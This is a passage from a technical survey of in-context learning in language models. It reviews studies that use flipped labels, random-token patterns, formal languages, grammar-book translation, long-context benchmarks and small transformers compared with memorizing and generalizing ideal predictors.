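Flipped labels can provide direct evidence against pure task recognition, in which the pairing of inputs with labels makes no difference. Wei and colleagues used equal numbers of examples for each label, so flipping changed only the pairing. The accuracy of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, whereas pure task recognition would have left it unchanged. The model could still have recognized a reversed version of the task from its training.

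These tests can require a model to learn very little. If it already distinguishes praise from complaint, it only needs to learn which one the label K stands for, and one clear example is enough. Kossen and colleagues set a harder task using private messages between two of the researchers. The model had to identify who wrote each message. No model could have learned these writing habits in training, and all the models except one did better than chance. Tasks built from random tokens remove familiar language altogether.

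Even when a model succeeds on an unfamiliar labelling, its success doesn't show how it chose the labels. In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested eight models with up to 40 billion parameters and found that a model that didn't recognize the task tended to copy the label of the example most similar to the query. When no example was similar, it tended to repeat the first example's label.

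In the helicopter example, copying the label of a similar word gave the same answer as fitting an internal model. More examples would help with both, by supplying closer matches or more data to fit. They would also help a model that only has to work out which symbol means praise. Any of these methods would therefore produce the rise in accuracy that Pan and colleagues found with symbols.

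## Few-shot tests on tasks the model cannot have met

If a model reads some examples and then follows a rule that its training never contained, it must have worked something out from the context, because it can't have recalled the rule. New tasks therefore seem to test task learning better than old tasks with new labels do, though success rules out only recall of that particular rule. The model may have assembled the rule from familiar parts, or used a general procedure, such as copying, that also works on the new task.

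What is new about a task matters. Some tasks are new only in content. A prompt might state that the capital of Orvenia is Tesk and later ask for Orvenia's capital. The names are invented, but looking up a stated fact is routine. Other tasks need a new combination of skills. The prompt "hot kalt, big klein, day" calls for the opposite in German, "Nacht". A model that can already produce opposites and translate into German only has to infer from the examples that the task combines them.

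A new rule is harder to create than a new combination of familiar ideas. One way to create a rule is to have a computer generate a random table of which symbols may follow which, then show the model strings that obey the table. The model still relies on familiar ideas, such as one symbol following another, so a new rule and a new combination differ only in degree.

Random generation also makes it easy to show that a pattern is new. If a pattern consists of ten words drawn from a list of 10,000, there are 10⁴⁰ possible patterns. A training set of a trillion tokens contains at most a trillion ten-token sequences, so the chance that it includes a given pattern is at most one in 10²⁸. Private data, as in the authorship test by Kossen and colleagues, gives some of the same assurance. Neither method guarantees that the rule is new. Ordinary text often repeats itself, so a model that repeats a random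 pattern is applying a rule it has already seen in training.

### Patterns made of random words

Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, gave six tasks to the ten Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and to several Llama models. Four of the tasks use only random tokens. The model has to:

- repeat a pattern that appeared earlier;
- repeat a pattern when different filler interrupts it each time;
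- give the word at a certain position in a list;
- give a label that depends on which of several words is present.

For instance, after "40 ids node → ids; Tim crane yes → crane; total mark Yolk →", the answer is "mark", because the rule is to give the second word. The table shows how often the right token was the model's top prediction, over 1,000 prompts per setting:

| Task | Pythia, 410 million | Pythia, 12 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
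|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a ten-token pattern | 99.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| The same, with ten filler tokens inside it | 45.2% | 70.7% | 93.7% |
| Give the first of four words | 61.9% | 77.8% | 87.8% |
| Give the second | 12.8% | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Give the third | 23.3% | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Give the fourth | 62.6% | 90.1% | 99.1% |
| Choose between two labels, no distracting words | 97.5% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
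| The same, ten distracting words | 65.7% | 66.9% | 71.8% |

Recall can't explain the score in the first row, because the sequences are very unlikely to have been in the training data. But the task doesn't require learning a new rule, since an induction head would suffice. In the middle rows, where the answer was the second or third word, the largest Pythia model scored about 25%, the same as choosing one of the four words at random. It may have learned to answer with a word from the latest list without learning which one. "Give the second word" is a simple rule, so a high score on pattern copying is weak evidence that a model will learn another rule from its examples.

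Niu and colleagues also found that even simple copying depends on which tokens make up the pattern. They had no token counts for most models, so they used each token's index in the vocabulary as a stand-in for its frequency. The method that builds these vocabularies merges the most common character sequences first, so common tokens tend to have low indices. Copying became less accurate as the index rose, with a correlation of −0.76 in the largest Pythia model and about −0.70 in two others.

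The models copied patterns they had never seen, but less reliably when the tokens were rare. This counts against both pure recall and a fully general rule. A model that only recalled sequences from training would fail on random ones whether their tokens were common or rare. A symbolic rule such as "find the earlier match and output what came next" treats tokens as interchangeable names, so it should work equally well on all of them.

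Niu and colleagues take this to refute the claim by Olsson and colleagues that induction works regardless of which tokens are involved. It does refute that claim about the behavior of whole models. It is less decisive about the mechanism, because a general copying procedure could still fail on poor inputs. Models get little training on rare tokens, so their representations of these tokens may be too similar for any attention head to match them reliably.

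Rarity may not fully explain the difficulty either. Performance was worse with tokens from every index range, including the lowest, than with a control set of frequent whole words. Many tokens are fragments of words, so some of the difficulty may come from seeing fragments where they never normally occur.

In the Pythia checkpoints, copying appeared between training steps 512 and 1,000, first on common tokens. The gap between common and rare tokens then narrowed but levelled off at around step 20,000, and it was about the same in all the models that could do the task. Niu and colleagues infer that neither more training nor larger models will close it. That is plausible for models like Pythia, but it is a long extrapolation from 12 billion parameters to today's largest models.

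The other two tasks combine the context with stored knowledge. One asks the model to translate a common word after several examples. The other asks it to imagine that two countries have swapped capitals, gives one country's new capital and asks for the other's. The answer doesn't appear in the prompt, so copying can't produce it. Translation improved gradually until late in training, while accuracy on the swapped capitals fluctuated. Translation is familiar, but the swap is a good example of a new combination because the model has to retrieve a capital from its weights and attach it to the wrong country.

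### A formal language the model has not seen

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces RegBench, a benchmark built from randomly generated finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, and each state determines which symbols can come next and which state each symbol leads to. RegBench automata have 4 to 12 states before simplification, an alphabet of 4 to 18 symbols, and up to four possible symbols from each state, all equally likely. Each prompt contains 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, and the model must predict each next symbol.

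Here is an automaton smaller than any in RegBench. It starts in state 1.

| State | Possible next symbols | State that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a or b, probability ½ each | 2 after a, 3 after b |
| 2 | c | 1 |
| 3 | c | 2 |

Suppose the prompt contains the strings "acbccac" and "bccacbcc", followed by the unfinished string "acbc". In the unfinished string, the b leads to state 3 and the c after it leads to state 2, so the next symbol must be c.

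A model could try to predict it by counting what followed c earlier in the prompt. There are eight such cases, leaving out the ends of strings: a twice, b three times and c three times. RegBench scores a prediction by its total variation distance from the true probabilities:

distance = ½ · Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

where p(x) is the probability the model gives to symbol x, q(x) is the true one, and the sum runs over all symbols. The distance is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 when the two have no symbol in common. Counting after c gives

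½ · (|0.25 − 0| + |0.375 − 0| + |0.375 − 1|) = 0.625

Counting what followed the pair "bc" does much better. That pair occurred three times before, always followed by c, so the distance is 0. This is called a 3-gram model because it uses runs of three symbols, two to match and one to predict.

The last two symbols always determine the state in this language, but in some others no fixed number is enough. Suppose a string that begins with a has to end in d, one that begins with b has to end in e, and any number of c's can come between. After two c's, a 3-gram model can't predict which ending is correct, but a model that had inferred the automaton still could.

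Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers and nine other kinds of network from scratch on strings from some automata, then tested them on strings from other automata. Transformers did best. Most of the other networks did worse than simple counting unless they had a great deal of training data, and no network did well with only one layer. In an eight-layer transformer, the researchers found an attention head that attended to whatever had followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols. This extends the induction head, which matches only one symbol.

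The transformer's predictions also looked like the product of counting. Over the first 100 symbols of the test prompts, the average distance between a large transformer's predictions and those of other predictors was:

| Compared with | Distance |
|---|---|
| A small network given only counts for runs of one, two and three symbols | 0.16 |
| A 3-gram model | 0.21 |
| A standard algorithm for inferring an automaton | 0.31 |
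| The true probabilities | 0.36 |

The transformer therefore probably had not fully inferred the automaton, although 100 symbols may be too few for any method to do so. The transformer also carried more information about the automaton's states than the other networks did, so it may have been doing more than counting. With enough training data, transformers predicted the true probabilities better than plain 3-gram models.

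RegBench is therefore fairly good evidence of task learning, in the sense of estimating something that training did not supply, since the model has never seen the test automaton. But the network learned how to approach the problem by training on thousands of other automata, and its method seems to be largely matching and counting. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* found that the depth-grown and looped models' advantage on this test peaked around the fourth string, which shows that they adapt faster but not that they use a different method.

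The same counting is useful in ordinary text. Akyürek and colleagues gave language models with 340 million parameters heads that match runs of symbols, and perplexity fell by up to 6.7%.

### Translation from a grammar book

A human language is a more natural test if the model hasn't already learned it. Tanzer and colleagues (2023) put a Kalamang grammar book in the prompt and reported that language models could then translate between Kalamang and English. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) asked which parts of the book made this possible.

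Kalamang has about 200 speakers, and its first grammar came out in 2022, from which Aycock and colleagues conclude that models had not seen the language in training. The date alone doesn't establish this for a model released in 2024. Better evidence comes from how badly Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash translated without any help. The scores below measure overlap with a reference translation, in characters and words, on a scale from 0 to 100:

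| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Only the book's translated sentences and words | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Only the rest of the book | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A separate word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |

The translated sentences and words make up less than a fifth of the book, but account for 85% of its benefit when translating into Kalamang and all of it when translating into English. The explanations help a good deal on their own, but they also mention Kalamang words, and a bare word list did better, so their benefit may not come from teaching the model grammar. Aycock and colleagues found that the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt predicted the scores well, and that the explanations had no significant effect beyond this. With only 100 test sentences, they could have missed a small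 effect.

The model could use grammar for other purposes. Aycock and colleagues gave it the translated sentences and a summary of features such as word order, then asked it to tell real Kalamang sentences from versions with the words rearranged. The summary improved accuracy by up to 3 percentage points. Court and Elsner, in *Shortcomings of LLMs for Low-Resource Translation*, tested translation from Southern Quechua to Spanish and attributed failures to problems with both finding and understanding the relevant material.

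So Gemini mostly learned new vocabulary. It already knew how to translate, and could probably guess much of the word order from the examples. A model that does better with a prompt has not necessarily learned from everything in it. The grammar book helped, but its explanations of grammar rules contributed little. Newer models may make better use of them.

### More examples, and inputs that change

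A model that has learned a rule should be able to apply it to inputs that differ from the examples. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tested this on GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and two open-weight models, with up to 100 examples in the prompt. The nine tasks included deciding whether a string has an even number of zeros, whether one string is the reverse of another, and whether a list of moves leads out of a maze. The inputs were mostly artificial symbols, so that the models couldn't rely on their knowledge of language.

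Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples. The models in effect solved the task of finding a fixed pattern in a string. They averaged 94%, and the maximum was 95% because de Wynter had deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data. Their best averages were only 61% on reversed strings and 63% on mazes, and guessing would score about 50% on either task. Conventional methods such as decision trees beat the language models' average on half the tasks.

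Some of the improvement with more examples came from learning the answer format. With two examples and no instructions, the models averaged 9–22% on five yes-or-no tasks, far below the 50% expected from guessing. De Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as wrong, and many of the models' answers must have failed for this reason. On one maze task, accuracy rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with 100, but only the part above 50% is clear evidence that the models had learned anything about mazes. When de Wynter separated format errors from wrong answers, the trends became flatter.

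Replacing the words of the instructions with random ones gives better evidence of learning from examples. The models did badly on these nonsense prompts at first, but came close to their performance on the originals as the number of examples grew, so they weren't simply recognizing a description of the task. They might still have recognized the task from the examples, since de Wynter used new strings but chose well-known problems.

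De Wynter tested how far the learning carried over by changing the process that generated the test inputs while keeping the rule and the examples the same. Accuracy fell as the test inputs grew less like the examples. It fell most with chain-of-thought prompts, in which the model writes out intermediate steps. Across five increasingly different test sets, accuracy with these prompts fell about 1.4 points from one set to the next, or between 5 and 6 points in all. With most other prompts, it fell about 2 points in all.

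De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, but not a robust one. The argument relies on a definition under which a learner must keep its error low on any distribution of inputs. This is stricter than the usual standard in learning theory, which tests a learner on the distribution its examples came from. The conventional methods also got worse on the changed inputs, except when counting zeros, so a decline of a few points hardly sets in-context learning apart from other kinds. The large differences between similar tasks are stronger evidence of a limit. De Wynter didn't test reasoning models, but expects them to do better while showing some of the same weaknesses.

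### New knowledge in long documents

In February 2026, Dou, Zhang and colleagues introduced CL-bench to test whether models can learn from realistic documents. Experts wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks based on them. They invented some of the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered some real material, and took the rest from recent or obscure sources. Contexts and tasks average about 10,400 tokens, and some reach 65,000.

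The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. When Dou and colleagues removed the contexts as a control, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks, according to *ContextGuard* (2026). The contexts were therefore essential, but both figures depend on strict scoring. Each task has an average of 16.6 requirements, and a model gets credit only if it meets all of them.

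If a model met each requirement independently with probability 0.92, it would solve 0.92^16.6, or about 25%, of tasks. With a probability of 0.75, it would solve less than 1%. Requirements in the same task are not really independent, but a score of 23.7% is compatible with meeting most requirements. Similarly, a score of 0.9% without the context means that the model could almost never give a complete answer, though it may still have known something relevant.

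Few results are available for newer models. On December 1, 2026, AnotherWrapper's *Cl Bench Leaderboard* (2026) listed scores for three models, with Tencent's Hy3 first at 23.8%. None of the three came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the list is a poor guide to what the best models can do now. A companion test, *CL-bench Life* (2026), uses everyday material. In one task, the model has to find the largest recurring waste of money in four months of bank statements. GPT-5.4 solved 19.3% of the tasks with the context and 1.7% without it.

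In most CL-bench tasks, the documents state the rules and the model only has to apply them, so these tasks don't test task learning as few-shot tests do. Only one category requires models to discover laws from data or work out how to act in a simulated environment. The ten models tested solved about 12% of its tasks on average, roughly 6 points less than in the other categories. But GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, more than its overall average, so inferring a rule isn't always harder than following a stated one.

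### Learning, applying and following instructions

A model can score low on a new task because it didn't take in the new information, took it in but applied it badly, or broke some unrelated instruction. CL-bench gives a rough idea of how common each cause is. Among GPT-5.1's failures, 55.3% involved ignoring part of the context, 61.5% involved misusing it, and 35.3% involved a formatting error. The figures add up to more than 100% because one answer can fail in several ways. Stronger models tended to ignore less of the context, but all ten models misused it in at least 60% of their failures.

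In one task, the context was a manual for a fleet of delivery drones. The user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material and told the model to call a function that would override the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the manual listed no such function. But its alternative plan left out the required airspace request and did not fill in the drone's number or destination. The response met two of the four requirements. The refusal shows that the model used the manual, but the task received the same score as it would have if the model had ignored the manual.

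Many failures seem to come from overlooking information stated in the prompt. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the specification items it examined to the task or its context, and 71.6% to an explicit statement there. GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points lower than the older GPT-5.1, which Dou and colleagues attribute to trouble with long chains of reasoning and stated constraints. The lower score therefore probably does not mean that GPT-5.2 was simply worse at learning.

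Follow-up tests could separate these failures. After the drone task, an experimenter could ask whether the manual requires an airspace request. A wrong answer would suggest that the model missed or misunderstood the rule, while a correct one would suggest that it processed the rule but failed to apply it. But the question itself draws attention to the rule, so a correct answer wouldn't prove that the rule was available to the model when it planned the delivery. Examining internal representations can help here, as when Lepori and colleagues found that models had encoded new meanings they couldn't use. Moving the rule next to the request would test whether distance was the problem, and scoring the plan separately from its format would show whether the model had produced a good answer in the wrong form.

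### What novelty can rule out

Using a new task can rule out recall of the answers, and generating its rule at random can also rule out recall of the rule. Such tests improve on those with familiar tasks because they show that the model's behaviour depends on information that only the context supplied. But the model may still draw on its weights by applying an old rule that resembles the new one.

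Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, found that when a model trained on several functions is given an unfamiliar one, it tends to apply whichever trained function has a low error on the new context. If a new rule agrees with a familiar one on 80% of inputs, a model could score 80% without learning the new rule. Its score should therefore be compared with that of the best familiar rule, not with chance. Its answers on the other 20% of inputs would show whether it had learned the new rule.

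As with new labels, success on a new rule does not show how the model solved the task. Failure is just as hard to interpret, because a model that learned the rule may still lose track of it or answer in the wrong format.

Testing large language models is also difficult because nobody can list every rule in their training data, so nobody can be certain which of those rules is closest to a new one. With a small model trained from scratch, the experimenter chooses the training tasks and can calculate what a predictor based only on those tasks would output.

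## Small models trained on tasks whose ideal predictors are known

Researchers who choose a small model's training tasks can calculate the ideal predictions for someone who knows only those tasks and for someone who knows the wider family the tasks were drawn from. They train a transformer on sequences from the chosen tasks, show it new sequences from seen and unseen tasks, and check which of the two sets of ideal predictions its outputs resemble.

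### Two ideal predictors and a coin

The memorizing predictor assumes that a sequence comes from one of the training tasks. It works out how probable each of those tasks is, given the context, and averages their predictions with these probabilities as weights:

M(next | context) = Σ p(w | context) · p(next | w, context), summed over the training tasks w

The generalizing predictor does the same for every task in the family, whether or not it appeared in training. For a continuous family, the sum becomes an integral:

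G(next | context) = ∫ p(w | context) · p(next | w, context) dw, taken over the whole family

Suppose half of the training coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, while the family contains every possible bias, all equally likely. After k heads in n flips, the generalizing predictor gives heads a probability of (1 + k)/(2 + n), which is 2/3 if the first flip lands heads. The memorizing predictor considers only the two training biases. The same flip raises its probability that the coin has the 90% bias from 0.5 to 0.9, so the probability of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

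On a 90% coin, the second flip matches the first 82% of the time, so the expected losses on the second flip are

memorizing: −0.82 ln 0.82 − 0.18 ln 0.18 = 0.471 nats

generalizing: −0.82 ln(2/3) − 0.18 ln(1/3) = 0.530 nats

The same calculation for an unseen 70% coin, where the flips match 58% of the time, gives the right half of this table:

| Flips seen | 90% coin, memorizing | 90% coin, generalizing | 70% coin, memorizing | 70% coin, generalizing |
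|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| One | 0.471 | 0.530 | 0.835 | 0.697 |
| Very many | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

On the familiar coin, the memorizing predictor's loss falls faster than the generalizing predictor's, although it only recognizes which of two coins it has been given. Measuring adaptation by how steeply loss falls on familiar tasks can therefore favour retrieval from the weights. On the 70% coin, the memorizing predictor converges on the 90% coin, and its loss ends higher than on its first prediction. The generalizing predictor ends at 0.611 nats, the lowest possible loss on that coin. Unseen tasks separate the two predictors, provided they aren't too similar to the training tasks, as an 89% coin would be.

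To place a trained model between the two, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, use a relative distance:

relative distance = (r + 1)/2, where r = [d(f, G) − d(f, M)] / d(G, M)

Here f is the model's predictions, and d measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. The relative distance is 0 for a model that matches the generalizing predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorizing predictor. If a model gives heads a probability of 0.70 after one head, and d is the difference in probability, then r = (0.033 − 0.12)/0.153 = −0.57 and the relative distance is 0.22.

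But a model that ignores the flip and answers 0.50 has a relative distance of 0, the same as a perfect generalizing predictor, because 2/3 lies between 0.50 and 0.82. Wurgaft and colleagues also report the absolute distances, which make such cases visible. The relative distance becomes uninformative when the two predictors nearly agree, as they do once the training tasks cover the family densely.

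### How many training tasks it takes

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of training tasks. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. An example consisted of eight random inputs and an output, which was the weighted sum of the inputs plus some noise, and the model saw up to 16 examples of a task. The memorizing predictor for this problem averages the training tasks' weight lists, favouring those that fit the examples:

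weight on a training task ∝ exp(−(sum of its squared errors on the examples) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, a variant of least squares.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor, so it did very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it began to beat the memorizing predictor on new tasks, although it could have achieved a lower training loss by memorizing.

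Raventós and colleagues then gave the model more sequences from the same tasks. When the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, this encouraged memorization, as one would expect. Above the threshold, extra training made the model more like ridge regression. Their standard training run had 128 million sequences, so even with 32,768 tasks the model saw each task about 3,900 times.

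The researchers tested whether the model might still be memorizing its training tasks, but imprecisely because there were so many. They blurred the memorizing predictor by replacing each training task with a cloud of similar ones, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred predictor. They also tested the transformer on new tasks halfway between two training tasks. It did worse than ridge regression when trained on 1,024 tasks, but equally well when trained on 32,768.

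The threshold varied with the model, its training and the task. It was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a smaller model, and making that model wider or deeper raised it. Penalizing large weights during training lowered it but made the predictions worse. When the number of inputs went from 8 to 16 to 32, the threshold only about doubled each time, surprisingly little given that the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. This growth harms the memorizing predictor much more, because a fixed number of training tasks covers the larger space more thinly.

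Raventós and colleagues conclude that more training data doesn't by itself produce good in-context learning. When the number of distinct training tasks was below a threshold, more data from the same tasks made the model worse at new ones.

### In-context learning that fades

A model that has learned to use its context may later stop doing so. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models on the kind of character-labelling task that Kapl and colleagues later used, in the version where each character's label stays the same across sequences. Three of the eight labelled images in each sequence showed the same character as the query, so a model could always answer correctly either by copying the label from the context or by remembering it from training.

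Singh and colleagues tested context use and memory separately. To test context use, they showed the model four images of each of two characters and assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random, so remembered labels did not help. To test memory, they kept the usual labels but left the query's character out of the context.

Accuracy on the context test rose and then declined, while the training loss kept falling and accuracy on the memory test slowly rose. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 training steps, before context use peaked. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. Making the model deeper had no consistent effect on the decline. Using more characters slowed it, and so did making some characters moderately more common than others. When the mix was extremely uneven, however, the model never learned to use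 the context.

A moderate penalty on large weights stopped the decline for the full length of training, though the model then memorized few labels. The penalty also helped when applied only to the feed-forward layers or only to the image encoder, but not when applied only to the attention layers. Other research suggests that feed-forward layers store much of what a model memorizes, so this is some evidence that memorization and context use draw on the same limited capacity. Wider models, which have more capacity, also lost the ability to use context more slowly.

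Singh and colleagues suspect that a model stops using context, even though doing so works on every training sequence, because attention never matches images perfectly and a remembered label can give a slightly lower loss. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) supports this explanation. When the context contained an image that matched the query image, the competing strategy had no long-run advantage, and the model kept using context.

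In these experiments, the models gradually stopped copying the label of a similar image in the context and retrieved the label from their weights instead. Both strategies are forms of retrieval, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model can lose the ability to infer a new rule.

### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues also found the more interesting kind of fading. They trained transformers on three families of tasks: predicting balls drawn from an urn with unknown proportions, linear regression, and labelling items that appeared earlier in the sequence. In all three, increasing the number of training tasks moved the models from the memorizing predictor towards the generalizing one. With an intermediate number of tasks, longer training moved them back towards the memorizing one. In the urn and regression families, models that could estimate an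 unfamiliar task from its examples therefore became worse at it later in training.

Their explanation is that training favours simple solutions at first and accurate ones later. They write the log odds of the memorizing predictor over the generalizing one as

η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks. ΔK is its disadvantage in complexity, where each predictor's complexity is estimated as the compressed size of the code and data it needs, raised to a power β. The memorizing predictor must store every training task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. The transformer's predictions should then be a weighted average of the two predictors', with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on the memorizing one.

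Early in training, N is small and the complexity term dominates, so the model generalizes. Later the loss term catches up. The switch comes when η = 0, at

N* = (ΔK / (γ · ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio in brackets would quadruple the time to the switch. Adding tasks raises ΔK. It also lowers ΔL, because the predictors become more alike. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore predicted that the time to the switch would grow faster than the number of tasks, and it did. If ΔL gets close enough to zero, the switch may never happen.

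Within each family, they fitted only α, β and γ, and the predicted weights correlated at 0.98 or higher with the relative distances they measured. The fit is impressive, but it covers only sequences from the training tasks, in settings they chose because two predictors account for nearly all of the models' behavior. The size of a compressed program is also only a rough measure of complexity for a transformer.

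This account conflicts with part of what Raventós and colleagues reported. Wurgaft and colleagues saw their models move gradually towards the memorizing predictor as training went on, even with many training tasks, which would make the threshold depend on how long the models are trained. They also dispute the description "non-Bayesian", which Raventós and colleagues use because a Bayesian who knew the training tasks would memorize them. But ridge regression is also Bayesian, with the whole family of tasks as its prior, and a learner with a strong enough preference for simplicity could reasonably choose it. This second disagreement is only about the label, since both papers describe the models' predictions in the same way.

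*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar sequence of events for documents generated from a mixture of D topics. With a vocabulary of K words, the general solution requires learning K² numbers, while the specialised solution requires about D × K. Above a certain number of topics, the model learns the general solution first, then replaces it with the specialised one after a period that lengthens with D.

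### Four phases and two thresholds

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for the circuits behind these changes. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states, so a full description of it is a table of 100 transition probabilities. The transformers went through up to four phases:

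| Phase | How the model predicts | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Simple generalizing | Gives each state the frequency it has had so far | The first attention layer averages over the sequence |
| Simple memorizing | Uses those frequencies to identify a training chain, then recalls its transitions | The same average, which the feed-forward layers combine with the current state |
| Full generalizing | Uses what followed earlier occurrences of the current state | An induction head |
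| Full memorizing | Uses neighbouring pairs of states to identify a training chain, then recalls its transitions | A "task recognition head" |

Every model first generalized in a simple way. Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains then memorized them, while those trained on more abruptly formed an induction head and generalized fully. Models trained on about 94 to 7,000 chains eventually switched to memorizing, but those trained on more seem to generalize indefinitely.

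The lower threshold depends on whether the model learns an induction head faster than it memorizes the chains. Memorizing takes longer with more chains, but an induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of their number. Whichever circuit gets ahead then receives most of the training signal. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models, each from a different random starting point, on 94 chains. Some formed an induction head early, while others had not formed one after 50,000 training steps. Slowing the induction circuit's learning roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorization, by telling the model which chain each sequence came from, raised it tenfold.

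The upper threshold seems to reflect a limit on what the model can store. The time that a model spent generalizing before it memorized grew roughly as

time ∝ (7,000 − K)^(−2)

where K is the number of chains. Going from 3,500 chains to 5,250 halves the distance to the threshold and so quadruples the wait. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, since nobody can train a model forever to check. Another extrapolation, from the share of chains that the models memorized, gave about 5,000. In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns a chain's identity into predictions cut the threshold by a factor of ten.

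Two thresholds could explain why Raventós and colleagues found a lasting change while Wurgaft and colleagues found slow drift. Only a model below its storage limit would eventually memorize. This explanation doesn't establish which side of the limit any of the regression models was on.

The task recognition head first turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence, and the final feed-forward layer combines the average with the current state to make a prediction. Gibson and colleagues took the average from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the model was processing a sequence from another chain. The model then predicted according to the first chain's transitions, much as inserting a function vector makes a language model perform a different task.

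In this setting, the induction head implements the generalizing solution. It averages over many matches to estimate the transition probabilities of a chain that the model has never seen, so induction heads are not evidence of mere retrieval.

The task recognition head doesn't imply memorization either. When the averaged vector had at least about 100 dimensions, enough to hold a whole transition table, and the training chains were sufficiently varied, the simplified circuit generalized to new chains without an induction head. Finding either circuit in a model doesn't show whether it has memorized its tasks, so one has to test it on tasks it hasn't seen.

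### When the task changes partway through

The predictors described so far assume that one task generates the whole sequence. If a coin lands heads 20 times and its replacement then lands tails ten times, the generalizing predictor still gives heads a probability of 21/32, or 0.66. After the ten tails alone, it would have given 1/12, or 0.08. A model that was ideal by this standard would therefore adapt slowly to the new coin.

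In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (April 2026) tested how old examples interfere with new ones. They trained small transformers on linear functions of two inputs and on quadratic functions, which use the squares of the inputs. No training sequence mixed the two types of function. In the tests, up to 20 linear examples came before up to 20 quadratic ones, and the model had to predict a quadratic output.

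With no linear examples, three or more quadratic ones brought the error close to zero. Adding linear examples usually raised the error, and adding more raised it further. Additional quadratic examples reduced it again, but each helped less than the one before. When the model had very few quadratic examples, however, a few linear ones could lower the error, perhaps by steering it away from functions with large coefficients.

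The order of training mattered too. Models trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest after a switch to quadratic examples. But they did much worse after a switch to linear examples, which suggests that they had partly forgotten linear functions. Models trained on a random mixture throughout recovered least from a switch to quadratic examples, and models trained on linear functions first and then on a mixture were in between.

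Rød and colleagues didn't compare these errors with those of an ideal predictor, so it is hard to say how much of the interference is a fault in the models. The task never changed within a sequence during training, so even a predictor that was ideal for the training data might make some of the same errors.

Models trained on such changes can handle them well. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on sequences of 30 regression examples in which the hidden weights changed at a random point between the 10th and the 20th. The ideal predictor takes every possible change point into account, in proportion to how well it explains the examples. In tests where the change came after the 12th example, the transformers' error jumped and then fell, closely following the ideal predictor's. When the new weights were roughly the negatives of the old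 ones, a model for which the change point was known in advance still used the old examples to predict the new outputs.

So a model's persistence with an old task may reflect what its training led it to expect more than any general inability to adapt.

### What carries over to large language models

Nobody can calculate a large language model's memorizing predictor, because its training tasks are unknown. The numerical thresholds from small models can't be applied to large ones either. They differ widely even between small models, and Raventós and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to divide ordinary text into tasks to count them. Varied training tasks probably favour generalization in language models too, but how much variety is enough is unknown.

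Singh and colleagues didn't test large language models, and it is still unknown whether in-context learning fades in them. Text has a huge number of distinct words, most of them rare, and both properties delayed fading in the small models. That might explain why no one had reported fading in language models by 2023, but it would also mean that longer training could still cause it.

Even in a small model, agreement with an ideal predictor may hold only for tasks like those in training. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) trained two-layer transformers to decide which of two distributions a point came from, given labelled examples from each. When the distributions differed in spread, the model was right 83.0% of the time, against 84.0% for the ideal rule. When they differed in their centres, the figures were 78.3% and 84.6%. The ideal rule had a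 slight advantage because it knew the true distributions, while the model had to estimate them. But that advantage does less to explain why the correlation between the model's outputs and the ideal ones fell from 0.86 to 0.57 when Chaudhry and Gadkari moved the centres much further than in training.

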